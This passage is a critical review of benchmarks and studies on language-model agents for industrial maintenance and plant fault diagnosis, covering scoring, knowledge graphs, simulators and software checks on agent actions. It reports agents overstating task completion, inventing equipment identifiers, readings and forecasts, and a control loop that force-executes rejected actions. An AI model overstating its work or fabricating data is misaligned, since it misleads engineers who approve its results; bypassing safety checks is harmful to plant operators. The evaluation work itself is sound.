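The paper reports overstated completion at 23.8 percent and unclear output at 21.4 percent. Both percentages imply a total of about 513, not the 881 runs, and that total is most likely the number of new failure labels. If the labels come from all 881 runs, the agent overstated what it had done in about 14 percent of runs.

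Overstated completion is especially harmful when a person has to approve the result. Suppose an agent searches for existing work orders on a pump, the search fails, and the agent reports that it found no duplicates. The engineer sees a completed check and has no reason to repeat it. Joo and Kim's agents also overstated completion, in their case of setpoint changes on a live plant. Poor error recovery makes such reports more likely, because an agent that cannot repair a failed search still has to submit a report.

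Software can catch some of these cases by comparing each claimed step with the log of tool calls. The clarity of an agent's prose is a poor guide to whether it retrieved the right data. In one follow-up study in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a team turned on extended reasoning for a planning model and ran 40 tasks. The share of answers rated clear rose from 61 to 92 percent and invented content fell from 12 to 5 percent, but the agents were no better at retrieving the right data. An engineer might have trusted the clearer answers more, although the data behind them was no more likely to be right.

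Around 10 percent of the failures in the published list were failures to ask for clarification. Patel and colleagues responded by letting the specialists ask the supervising model questions during a task. Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59 to 66 percent, or about ten more tasks out of 141.

This is encouraging, but the gain comes from a single rerun, and Maverick probably graded its own output, since it was also the benchmark's main judge. Its new score is slightly above GPT-4.1's 65 percent, but GPT-4.1 did not have the same feature. The questions also went to a supervising model, which may be unable to answer them if the user's request is ambiguous. The experiment did not test whether agents ask a person when they should.

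### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries the same task again. *AssetOpsBench* measures this reliability with Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. Pass^k is much stricter than Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

If the agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, attempts are independent, and there are *N* tasks, then

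Pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*_Nᵏ) / *N*

Agents with the same average can differ greatly on this measure.

| How an agent reaches 65 percent | One attempt | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 65% chance of success each time | 65% | 12% |
| Half the tasks have a 90% chance, half have 40% | 65% | 30% |
| The same 65% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail | 65% | 65% |

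The agent in the bottom row is far easier to use safely, because engineers can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks. A correct answer from the agent in the top row is only weak evidence that it will answer the same question correctly again.

Patel and colleagues report only Pass^1, the ordinary success rate, so their scores don't show which row GPT-4.1 is closest to. They also ran the agents at a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word and so reduces variation between runs. Even five successes out of five would be weak evidence for a safety claim, which needs far more tests.

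### Invented equipment and knowledge graphs

In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) examined failures on AssetOpsBench and found that agents had invented equipment identifiers, made up sensor readings and miscounted events.

Identifiers are easy to get wrong because they look alike and one machine can have several. Chiller 9, for example, is also CU02009 in the work-order tasks. If an agent searches for alerts under an identifier that doesn't exist, many databases return an empty list without an error. The agent may then report that the chiller has had no alerts, a reassuring answer that gives nobody a reason to check the identifier.

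Confusion can also arise outside the model. One follow-up team sped up its agents with a cache, which stores earlier answers and reuses them for similar questions. Reusing an answer was correct only about 75 percent of the time, partly because questions with nearly the same wording can concern different machines.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's remedy is to use a knowledge graph in place of the separate documents and tables that agents search in AssetOpsBench. The graph stores each chiller, sensor and failure mode as a node and connects them with labelled links, such as one from a sensor to the failure it can detect. Instead of counting events or matching records itself, the language model writes a short query for the database to run.

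They tested this on 139 of the tasks, with the following results.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 searching documents (IBM's published result) | 65% | IBM's criteria, Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
| GPT-4.1 writing graph queries | 83% | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's pass/fail scorer |
| GPT-4.1 writing graph queries | 71% | IBM's criteria, GPT-4o as judge |
| Hand-written queries and answers, no language model | 99% | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's pass/fail scorer |

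The gain is 18 points under one scoring method and about 6 under the other. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison, though the two judges still differ. The graph system scored 0.51 on data retrieval under IBM's criteria, well below the 0.77 that IBM reported for GPT-4.1 with documents. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the low score to forecasting tasks, which a database query cannot perform and which scored zero on retrieval. Yet a version of the system using GPT-4o passed 21 of the 23 forecasting tasks on their own scorer, so their scorer looks lenient.

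The graph did not help until the researchers tuned the prompt. Their first version passed 55 percent of tasks, below the document baseline, because the description of the graph gave the model the wrong field names. Better descriptions and examples raised this to 78 and then 83 percent. The researchers tuned the prompt on the same 139 tasks they used for testing, so scores at a new plant could be lower at first. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database they used.

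The 99 percent result is weak evidence about agents, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote the rules with these types of tasks in mind. In 53 of the 139 cases, the answer came from knowledge built into the program, not from the graph.

Even so, it is sensible to move the counting out of the language model, because a database gives the same count every time and an engineer can read the query. But the model can still invent a machine name, and a query for a non-existent chiller will return zero events, so the software needs to check that the machine exists. Somebody also has to build the graph correctly. Plant records may call one machine "CH06", "Chiller-6" and "Chiller #6", so whoever loads the data has to match the names. If they merge two different machines by mistake, every later query about those machines will repeat the error.

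Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also let a language model fill gaps in the graph. When the graph had no entry for a type of equipment, such as an electric motor, the model listed possible failures and the sensors that would detect them. These answers passed 72 of 88 tasks. Each addition is labeled as model-written so that engineers can review it later. The usual error was a missing failure mode, which is hard to spot in review because the listed entries may all be correct. An agent that later uses the list to explain a fault may never consider the real cause.

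### Work orders, with better tools

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) used 36 work-order tasks to test an agent that writes Python code. The agent had ready-made functions for jobs such as retrieving repairs, grouping them and linking alerts to likely faults. It completed 72 percent of the tasks with Granite 3.1 8B and 56 percent with Mistral Large, both of which are now old models.

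These appear to be the same 36 tasks on which a slightly newer Granite model scored 2 in AssetOpsBench. For instance, the two tasks about grouping repairs are numbered 11 and 24 here, and 411 and 424 in AssetOpsBench. Here the agent worked without a supervising model, and another language model reviewed its runs before the researchers checked the function calls. The increase from 2 to 26 tasks is therefore another sign that scores depend heavily on the tools and the marking.

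Most of the failures were programming errors, such as broken syntax and undefined variables, and the agent often repeated the same mistake until it ran out of steps. Reviewing a failed attempt and starting again helped. In a separate experiment, Granite completed 24 tasks with one round, 28 with up to three and 29 with up to five. When the researchers removed the step in which the model reasons before writing code, the figures fell to 12, 16 and 20. Granite had completed 26 tasks in the main test under what look like the same settings as the 24-task result, so results may vary between runs even at a temperature of 0.

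Zhou and Patel then removed most of the ready-made functions and ran six tasks with Mistral Large. The model could still filter and summarize work orders. It failed to predict future work orders with both the original request and extra guidance, and when given the most detailed instructions, it invented an answer. For a plant, an invented prediction is worse than a failed run because it may go unnoticed.

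The predictions were weak even with the proper function. The function uses a Markov model, which estimates the next type of work order from the current one, based on how often each type followed another in the past two years. The top prediction was right 29.4 percent of the time for Chiller 9 and 65.4 percent for Chiller 13.

The model's result on Chiller 13 is less impressive than it looks because that machine's maintenance is repetitive. Routine maintenance makes up 68.3 percent of its work orders, while the most common type on Chiller 9 makes up 30.4 percent. If the test period had the same mix, always guessing each machine's most common type would have done slightly better than the model on both.

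### Hidden tasks and newer scores

A public benchmark gets less informative as people tune their systems to it, and newer models may have seen its tasks and answers in training. IBM therefore ran a competition with hidden tasks. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (2026) describes the competition platform, which runs each team's code and returns scores and a summary of failures grouped by similarity, but not the full logs.

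*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered but only 11 produced valid entries in both parts. One part tested planning and the other tested how well a system carried out a fixed plan. All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B.

In planning, teams that did well on the public tasks tended to do well on the hidden ones, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In execution, the correlation was −0.13, close to zero. The evidence is too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that public execution scores don't predict hidden performance. The comparison includes only 13 teams, and the plausible range for the execution correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Each test had just 11 tasks, so a single task was worth 9 points and luck could easily reorder the teams.

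The three hardest tasks in the public set and the three hardest in the hidden set all involved work orders, and each had a rate of invented content above 73 percent. The strongest execution entries mostly kept the agent's basic design and added safeguards, such as catching a bad intermediate result and falling back to another method.

Among newer tests, *PHMForge* gives the best picture of more recent models. Its tasks cover eight kinds of equipment, including aircraft engines and batteries, and agents can call 39 specialized tools. The best system passed 80.8 percent of the tasks, compared with GPT-4.1's 65 percent on AssetOpsBench, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The PHMForge results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

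Results again varied widely around the average. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report a pass rate of 84.1 percent on bearings and 42.7 percent on motors. When they reworded requests in the vaguer language operators tend to use, the pass rate fell from 80.6 to 48.6 percent. Without the specialized tools, the best system's completion rate dropped to 25 percent. A plant that has tested an agent only with carefully written questions about bearings has therefore learned little about how it will handle a vague question about a motor.

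*Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends AssetOpsBench to power transformers. To produce tasks faster, it uses software to generate them from engineering standards instead of writing them by hand. This makes it easier to test an agent on questions it has not seen before, but these tasks may lack the unusual circumstances of a real plant, such as the switched-off chiller in scenario 507.

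None of these tests tracks the results of an agent's advice in a working plant. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking benchmark rankings to how often operators override an agent, how many false alarms it raises, or whether it prevents incidents.

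## Language models that explain faults in simulated plants

An agent can correctly detect that a plant is behaving abnormally but misdiagnose the cause, because different causes may produce almost the same readings.

Diagnoses are hard to score in a real plant because people may never establish the true cause of a fault. In a simulator, researchers insert the fault themselves, so they know the cause. A popular simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, published in 1993 and based on a real chemical plant. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover raw material from the product. It includes 41 measurements, 12 adjustable controls and 21 built-in faults, 15 of which have known causes.

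*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) used this simulator to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview could explain faults. Both models are now far out of date, but their mistakes are still instructive. Two 2026 studies test newer models on the same plant.

### From 53 signals to six

FaultExplainer, the tool that Khan and colleagues built, starts with principal component analysis. This method finds which measurements move together in normal operation and replaces them with a smaller number of combined measurements, called components. If two pressures usually rise and fall together, one component can represent most of the variation in both. FaultExplainer keeps enough components to capture 90 percent of the normal variation.

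The software then calculates the *T*² statistic, which measures how far the plant is from normal operation:

*T*² = *x*ᵀ *P* *Λ*⁻¹ *P*ᵀ *x*

Here *x* lists the current readings, each in standard deviations from its normal average. The columns of *P* are the components the software kept, and *Λ* contains the normal variance of each. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to movements that are rare in normal operation. If the software keeps every component, *T*² equals the square of the Mahalanobis distance in Intel's anomaly index.

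For example, suppose the reactor and separator pressures have a correlation of 0.8. The reactor pressure is now 2 standard deviations above its average, and the separator pressure is 1 standard deviation below its average.

| Component | Value | Normal variance | Value² ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressures moving together | (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.71 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Pressures moving apart | (2 + 1)/√2 = 2.12 | 0.2 | 22.5 |

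The total, *T*², is 22.8. With 500 normal readings to learn from, the alarm threshold is about 9.3, so this is clearly abnormal.

*T*² also splits into a contribution from each variable. In the example, the reactor pressure contributes 15.6 and the separator pressure 7.2. FaultExplainer gives the language model the six variables with the largest contributions, their percentage changes from normal, and a written description of the plant. The model then writes an explanation of what happened and why.

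The ranking can mislead the model. Suppose the reactor pressure has risen and the separator pressure has followed it to 1.6 standard deviations above average, but the separator's sensor reads 2.6 standard deviations too low. The readings would be the same as in the example, but the broken sensor would have the smaller contribution. A fault in one variable can raise the contributions of others, which engineers call the smearing effect. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a simulation with an error in one of 15 variables. The contributions identified that variable but were also high for four others.

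Compression can also discard evidence of a fault. In the example, the first component alone captures 90 percent of the normal variation, so FaultExplainer's rule would drop the second component. *T*² would then be 0.3, too low to raise an alarm. Many monitoring systems add a second statistic, the squared prediction error, to measure what the retained components leave out. *Root-KGD* (2024) describes both statistics as widely used, but Khan and colleagues describe only *T*². Relying on *T*² alone may partly explain why their detector missed 4 of the 15 faults, though some Tennessee Eastman faults barely disturb any measurement.

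FaultExplainer raises an alarm only after six high values in a row. Each has a 1 percent chance of occurring in normal operation, so Khan and colleagues put the false alarm rate at one in a trillion. That calculation assumes the readings are independent, but a plant's successive readings are usually similar, so the real rate is likely to be much higher.

### How the explanations scored

For the 11 faults that the detector caught, Khan and colleagues first gave the models a list of the 15 known causes and asked for the three most likely. They counted an answer as correct if any of the three was right. They also accepted some near matches, such as a sudden change in cooling-water temperature when the true fault was a random fluctuation in it. This was reasonable because the models received readings from a single moment, which could not distinguish the two.

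The published scores fall sharply under stricter counting, which the paper's list of answers makes possible.

| What counts as correct | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three causes, near matches allowed (published score) | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| First cause listed, near matches allowed | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| First cause listed, exact match only | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

A program that ignored the data and always named faults 4, 5 and 8 would match GPT-4o's published score of 7 out of 11, because many other faults count as near matches for those three. Someone would need hindsight to choose that list, but a useful diagnostic tool should still score higher. GPT-4o also named the same cause, a loss of raw material A, for all 11 faults and was right about one of them.

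The models could reason well when the readings pointed clearly to one cause. In fault 7, the supply pipe for raw material C lost pressure. The valve on that feed opened 13 percent further while the flow through it fell 9 percent. Both models correctly inferred that the control system was opening the valve to compensate for low supply pressure.

In a second test, the models had no list of causes, as they would with a fault nobody had seen before. Both gave a correct or related cause for 8 of the 11 faults. "Related" is a loose standard, and some of GPT-4o's answers were very general, such as suggesting a control system malfunction for four of the faults.

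### Wrong causes that explain every reading

In fault 10, the temperature of the stream that carries C fluctuates, and the plant has no sensor to measure it. The models received six variables, including the flow of A, which rose 44 percent, and steam to the stripper, which rose 10 percent.

GPT-4o attributed the fault to a loss of A, although the measured flow of A had gone up. o1-preview's answer was wrong but harder to dismiss, because it accounted for all six readings. It proposed that the reactions had slowed, perhaps because of an ageing catalyst, so the control system was adding more A and using more steam to remove the unreacted material.

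Khan and colleagues partly blame the choice of variables. A better selection might have helped, but it could not have included the temperature of the stream that carries C, because the plant does not measure it. The steam readings were still a clue, since that stream enters the plant through the stripper and its temperature affects how much steam the stripper needs.

In fault 13, the speed of the reactions slowly drifts. Without the list of causes, o1-preview incorrectly diagnosed a shortage of raw material D and again gave explanations for all six readings. It also gave explanations for all six in its correct diagnoses of faults 2 and 7, so an engineer could not have used the number of readings explained to tell the good explanations from the bad ones.

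A fluent explanation can mislead because a model that knows some chemistry can usually connect any six readings to some cause, and engineers who read a complete account have less reason to look for another. They would learn more from a reading that could prove the account wrong. For example, a shortage of D should reduce the flow of D, which the plant measures, but that flow was not among the six variables, and FaultExplainer's model could not request more data. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) lets a model request more signals as it narrows down the cause.

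Giving a model more data does not guarantee that it will choose the right diagnosis. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examines agents that diagnose software failures. In 84 to 95 percent of the runs where Qwen3.7-Plus located the fault wrongly, it had considered and rejected the true cause. The paper recommends tools that look for evidence against a diagnosis, which seems sensible for process plants too.

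### Overlapping faults in a heating and cooling system

FaultExplainer's tests used one fault at a time. *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi, 2025) simulated a building's heating and cooling system with three faults that could overlap: a refrigerant leak, a failing compressor and a blocked filter. The simulator produced hourly readings from nine sensors over ten days.

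The researchers compared GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano with simple threshold rules. They gave the models the raw readings, summary statistics such as averages and trends, or both. The models' first task was to determine whether anything was wrong in the latest hour.

Here the best set-ups for both models caught 99 percent of the faulty hours, and 73 percent of the hours they flagged were faulty. Their accuracy was also 73 percent. These figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of all hours were faulty and the models flagged nearly every hour, faulty or not. The simple rules also flagged nearly every hour. The models scored slightly better with summary statistics than with raw readings, mostly because they flagged even more hours.

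Asking the models to name the faults was a more informative test. The prompt described how each fault usually affects the sensors, and the models answered yes or no for each fault. Either a single model judged all three faults or a separate model judged each one. The table shows results without reference data from normal operation, since adding that data made little difference.

| System | Share of flagged faults that were real | Share of real faults flagged | Accuracy |
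|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one model for all faults | 49% | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one model per fault | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one model for all faults | 37% | 35% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one model per fault | 29% | 95% | 29% |
| Simple rules | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The rules had the highest accuracy because they never named a fault, which was the right answer 71 percent of the time. GPT-4o was more useful, although about half of the faults it named were not there.

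The rules probably fail partly because faults overlap. In the simulator, a severe leak raises compressor power by 20 percent and lowers the pressure entering the compressor by 30 percent. A severe compressor fault cuts the power by 70 percent and raises that pressure by 20 percent. Together, they reduce the power by 64 percent and the pressure by 16 percent. The rule for a leak requires higher power and the rule for a compressor fault requires higher pressure, so neither fires.

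The written explanations could contradict the data they cited. In one false alarm, the model flagged an airflow of 1,000 as far above the usual maximum, after listing 1,000 as the maximum in the earlier data.

Lee and colleagues also tried teaching the models from feedback. In a simulation where a filter blocked repeatedly over 20 days, they added the correct answers to the next prompt after each round. Most set-ups got worse and kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period. One GPT-4o set-up learned to report normal operation but then missed the final fault.

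The experiment did not test whether the models' stated confidence was calibrated, for example, whether diagnoses given with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. Engineers would need evidence of calibration before using a model's confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

Other studies have used data from real equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews nine papers on fault diagnosis in heating and cooling. Six used past field data, two used laboratory or user tests, and one relied entirely on simulation.

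### Newer models on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Neither of the 2026 studies repeats FaultExplainer's exact test, so their scores don't measure progress directly. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent models a summary of all the plant's variables and asked them to choose between normal operation and five faults. The models averaged 65 percent over 150 simulated runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 83 percent.

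A conventional classifier, trained on 300 labelled runs, also scored 83 percent. When Kim told the models the classifier's answer, their average rose to 77 percent, still below the classifier's. They kept their own wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier could have corrected them. They gave up a correct answer in only 15 of the 99 cases where the classifier alone was wrong. Telling them to weigh both sources carefully did not help.

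These results are not enough to justify using the classifier alone in a plant. It reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, while the language models by themselves did so in 8 of 175 attempts. Because plants run normally most of the time, the classifier's false alarms would far outnumber its correct ones, as with Intel's alerts. It also needs labelled examples of each fault, which many plants lack. Kim ran the main test at a low reasoning setting. At a high setting, four of the models improved by about 5 points on their own, but with the classifier's help they still did not clearly beat the classifier alone.

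The second study, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), reports more favourable results. In it, models responded to faults while the simulation ran. Claude Sonnet 5, at high reasoning effort, identified the cause in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in an emergency shutdown. Across all 39 episodes, the four set-ups tested were right in 74 to 85 percent.

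The perfect score came from a fairly easy test. The models chose from 12 causes, and an episode counted as correct if any of up to 12 diagnoses was right. Twelve of the 15 episodes involved the same basic fault, an imbalance in the raw materials. In one episode, the model GLM-5.2 correctly identified a problem with the raw materials, then switched its diagnosis to a feed loss that had not happened. Its adjustments shut the plant down, yet the episode would still count as a correct diagnosis.

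In another shutdown, Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort mistook the imbalance for a sticking valve, and its corrections failed. At high effort, in the same episode, it found the right cause and kept the plant running. This single case shows that the diagnosis can matter a lot, but a correct one is not always necessary. A fixed table of rules kept the plant running in all 15 dangerous episodes while naming the right cause in only two.

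Other software can also diagnose the fault, leaving the language model only to explain it. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system in which a physics-based tool makes the diagnosis. *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a similar system that uses neural networks to diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. In one example, the networks gave fault 15 about a 30 percent chance and fault 21 about 29 percent, and the language model recommended checking for both. The true cause was one of the alternatives it listed, not fault 15. A report like this is more useful than a confident explanation of fault 15 alone, but it can be only as accurate as the networks' diagnosis.

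### Correlation, causes and equipment diagrams

Statistics from normal operation show which readings move together but not why. In the two-pressure example, the correlation is 0.8 whether the reactor drives the separator, the separator drives the reactor, or something else drives both.

Automatic control makes causes even harder to see. If the cooling water gets warmer, the controller opens the cooling valve until the reactor is back at its setpoint. The reactor temperature then looks normal and the valve position looks abnormal, although nothing is wrong with the valve. A dirty heat exchanger could produce the same pattern. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) examined which variables drove a neural network's diagnoses on the Tennessee Eastman plant. These variables helped identify the affected part of the plant but were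 only sometimes close to the root cause.

Software can also try to learn a causal graph from the data. Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, found that such graphs agreed closely with a ranking of important variables. This is weak evidence that the graphs are correct, because both came from data on the same process and could share the same errors. A better test is to change a variable and see what happens, and engineers may prefer to do this in a simulation first.

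Equipment diagrams show what the readings don't, including which pipes connect which vessels and where each sensor is. Software can use this information to rule out a cause that has no path to the abnormal readings. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to turn these diagrams into a graph that a language model can query. In the 15-variable simulation, adding the known structure of the process made the faulty variable much easier to isolate.

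Recent models can diagnose faults very well when they have a good description of how the system is connected. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) tests agents on nine invented faults in telecom and data-centre networks, giving them the network's layout as a graph. The best model named the root cause every time, and in 96.7 percent of runs it also cited exactly the right evidence. Accuracy fell when the evidence was spread over several parts of the network.

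A map of the plant helps less when many causes have a plausible path to the symptoms. The Tennessee Eastman plant recycles gas from the separator back to the reactor, so a disturbance in one vessel can reach most of the others. For fault 13, the true cause and the wrong one given by o1-preview both act through the reactor, so no pipe drawing could separate them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found a related problem in cloud computing, where agents that explored a system graph got better at tracing how a failure could have spread, but often no better at identifying what had failed. In a plant, a well-traced path could make a wrong explanation more convincing.

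Regrouping data by equipment may not help either. When Kim sorted the Tennessee Eastman readings by subsystem, the models were no better at resisting wrong advice. Calculations specific to the fault helped in tests on bearings. A damaged bearing vibrates at frequencies that depend on its dimensions and speed, and when Kim supplied those frequencies, average accuracy on one dataset rose from 41 to 66 percent. On another dataset, similar information nearly eliminated missed faults, but the share of healthy bearings that the models misclassified as damaged rose from 26 to 88 percent.

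## Testing proposals with simulations and fixed rules

Software can check an agent's proposed action before any equipment moves, even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong and nobody has noticed. Fixed rules compare the action with limits, permissions or a diagram of the plant. A simulation estimates the action's effects.

### A speed change that overfills a tank

Suppose a pump running at 50 percent speed sends 12 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank, and a second pump removes water at the same rate. The tank has a floor area of 4 square metres, the water is 2 metres deep, and the tank overflows at 3 metres. An agent proposes raising the first pump to 75 percent speed to correct what looks like a low flow. A range check accepts the proposal because the pump's limit is 90 percent.

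If flow is proportional to speed, the inflow rises to 18 cubic metres an hour while the outflow stays at 12. The extra 6 cubic metres an hour, spread over 4 square metres, raise the level by 1.5 metres an hour, so the tank overflows after 40 minutes.

The range check misses this because 75 percent is an acceptable speed for the pump. A simulation catches it by tracking the flows in and out, if it runs long enough. After 30 minutes the water is only 2.75 metres deep, so a half-hour simulation that looks for an overflow would find none. An engineer could also write a rule against letting inflow exceed outflow when the tank is more than half full, but someone would have to think of the hazard first.

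### Trying each action in a digital twin

In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) put a simulation between a language model and a simulated mixing unit. The unit's central pump moves liquid from three tanks into a fourth. A pipe clogs, and the right response is to increase the pump's power.

At each step, a program sends the model the current state of the plant and a description of how the plant works. The model replies with a list of actions, such as closing an inlet valve and setting the pump to a higher power. The program tries these actions in the digital twin, and a script checks them against fixed rules. If they pass, the program sends them to the plant. If they fail, it sends the model a second prompt with an explanation of the problem and a request for better actions.

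The researchers tried GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini with three ways of describing the plant. Each combination had 15 expected actions.

| Plant description | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: retries | GPT-4o mini: correct | GPT-4o mini: retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| State and piping diagrams | 14 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The models got 79 of 90 actions right. They got every valve action right but missed 11 pump actions, the kind needed to overcome the clog. The overall score therefore overstates how well they handled the fault.

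Gill and colleagues appear to have run each combination once, since they set the model's temperature to 0 and expected repeat runs to give identical answers. They compared the descriptions with each other, but not with a conventional controller or with the same agent working unchecked. They don't report decision times in seconds, but they warn that delays could be longer in continuous processes than in the batch process they tested.

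The paper also describes a safety system that takes over, by shutdown or manual intervention, when the agent runs out of retries. But the published algorithm sends the rejected action to the plant after the last retry, in a step labelled "Force execution". This may have been a shortcut to let the simulation finish, but in a real plant it would remove the protection just when every proposal had failed the check.

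### Language models that check each other

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) used a similar loop on real equipment, two small laboratory heaters. The agent had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them.

In one example, the model proposed 0.25 watts for each heater, although one was already hotter than the other. This proposal passes the power check, which accepts any value from 0 to 0.3 watts. A temperature check is therefore needed to determine whether the average temperature would move closer to the target over the next 30 seconds. If it would not, the model is prompted again for new values. After a fixed number of attempts, the program applies the best proposal, even if none has passed.

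Both checkers are language models too, so they can make the same mistakes as the agent. The temperature checker is instructed to predict temperatures from a heat balance, which the models in these experiments did badly. Some ignored heat losses. In one comparison, the true temperature rose by about half a degree in 27 seconds, while the model predicted a rise of almost four. If the agent and the checker both ignore heat losses, the checker will approve the agent's mistake.

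Even the power check may be flawed, because one of its instructions gives the upper limit as 30, apparently a percentage, while the proposals are in watts. Ordinary code can contain the same mistake, but an engineer can find it there by entering 0.5 and seeing whether the code rejects it.

The researchers compared the agent with a PID controller, the standard type of feedback controller in industry. On the real heaters, the average error was 0.76 degrees with PID control and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. In simulation, it was 0.21 with PID control, 0.62 with GPT-3.5 and 0.82 with the newer GPT-4o. The agent's simulated error with GPT-3.5 was about three times as large as the PID controller's, so it did clearly worse than a much simpler controller, although Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar.

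The agent was also slow. Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each setting was meant to last 30 seconds. The temperatures kept changing while the model was retrying, so its information went out of date, which led to more retries. Decisions took 12 seconds on average in the simulation, which the researchers paused while the model worked.

The same study tested retries on a simpler problem. The model received a map listing plant states and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a fault to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route on all 180 random maps within five retries. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, found one on only 25 percent of the largest maps on the first attempt and 30 percent after retries. It often proposed routes that the checker had already rejected.

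### Keeping the language model out of the decision

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes the Autonomous Action Execution framework, which confines the language model to a monitoring layer. The model reads control-room data, measurements, piping diagrams and operating procedures, and writes a proposal. Conventional software with fixed logic then verifies the proposal and carries it out.

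Suppose the model responds to high reactor pressure by proposing to open valve XV-12. The software looks for XV-12 in a graph of the piping diagram and rejects the proposal if the tag is not in the graph or belongs to a sensor. It also checks the valve's fail state, the position the valve takes when it loses power or air, and traces which equipment lies downstream. It then compares the action with a list of forbidden actions. Only a proposal that passes all these checks goes to the execution software.

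Schall tested the framework in five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman plant, and compared versions that used more or less of the framework. Over 50 runs, the models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the scenario. The software caught every invalid proposal of the types it was built to catch. It also missed none in a separate test with 43 proposals written to probe it.

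The perfect score is unsurprising, because looking up a tag that does not exist will always show that it does not exist. The test shows that the software works as designed, but not how many dangerous proposals fall outside its rules. It also does not measure how often the checker wrongly rejects good proposals, so a checker that rejected everything would get the same score.

In the tank example, the pump exists and software can change its speed. The diagram shows that the pump feeds the tank but not how fast the tank is filling, so these structural checks could not predict that the tank would overflow in 40 minutes.

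### Comparing the checks on one plant

These three studies used different plants and scoring, so they can't show which kind of check works best. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five set-ups on one simulated plant, which makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The study used 20 fault scenarios and four small language models, for 500 runs in all.

Every set-up had a range check, and four added further checks. One had the same language model review the proposal in a second call. Another simulated the next 30 minutes with a digital twin. The third used fixed rules, and the fourth combined fixed rules with a 30-minute simulation.

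The rules follow a design from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). With each proposed action, the agent must submit a structured record stating the evidence for it, the hazard it addresses and the procedure steps already done. The software also checks whether the agent has the authority to take the action. Failing any one test rules out the proposal, however well it does on the others.

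The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Without an agent, 18 did.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language-model call | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
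| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Adding a check made almost no difference for the three larger models when they decided once per event. The checks helped more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, which gave it more chances to do damage. A second call to the same model never clearly helped.

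The large gain for Llama 3.2 3B may have come from the required record prompting the model to act. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing when it had only a range check, but with the fixed rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Blocking bad actions therefore probably does not explain the gain.

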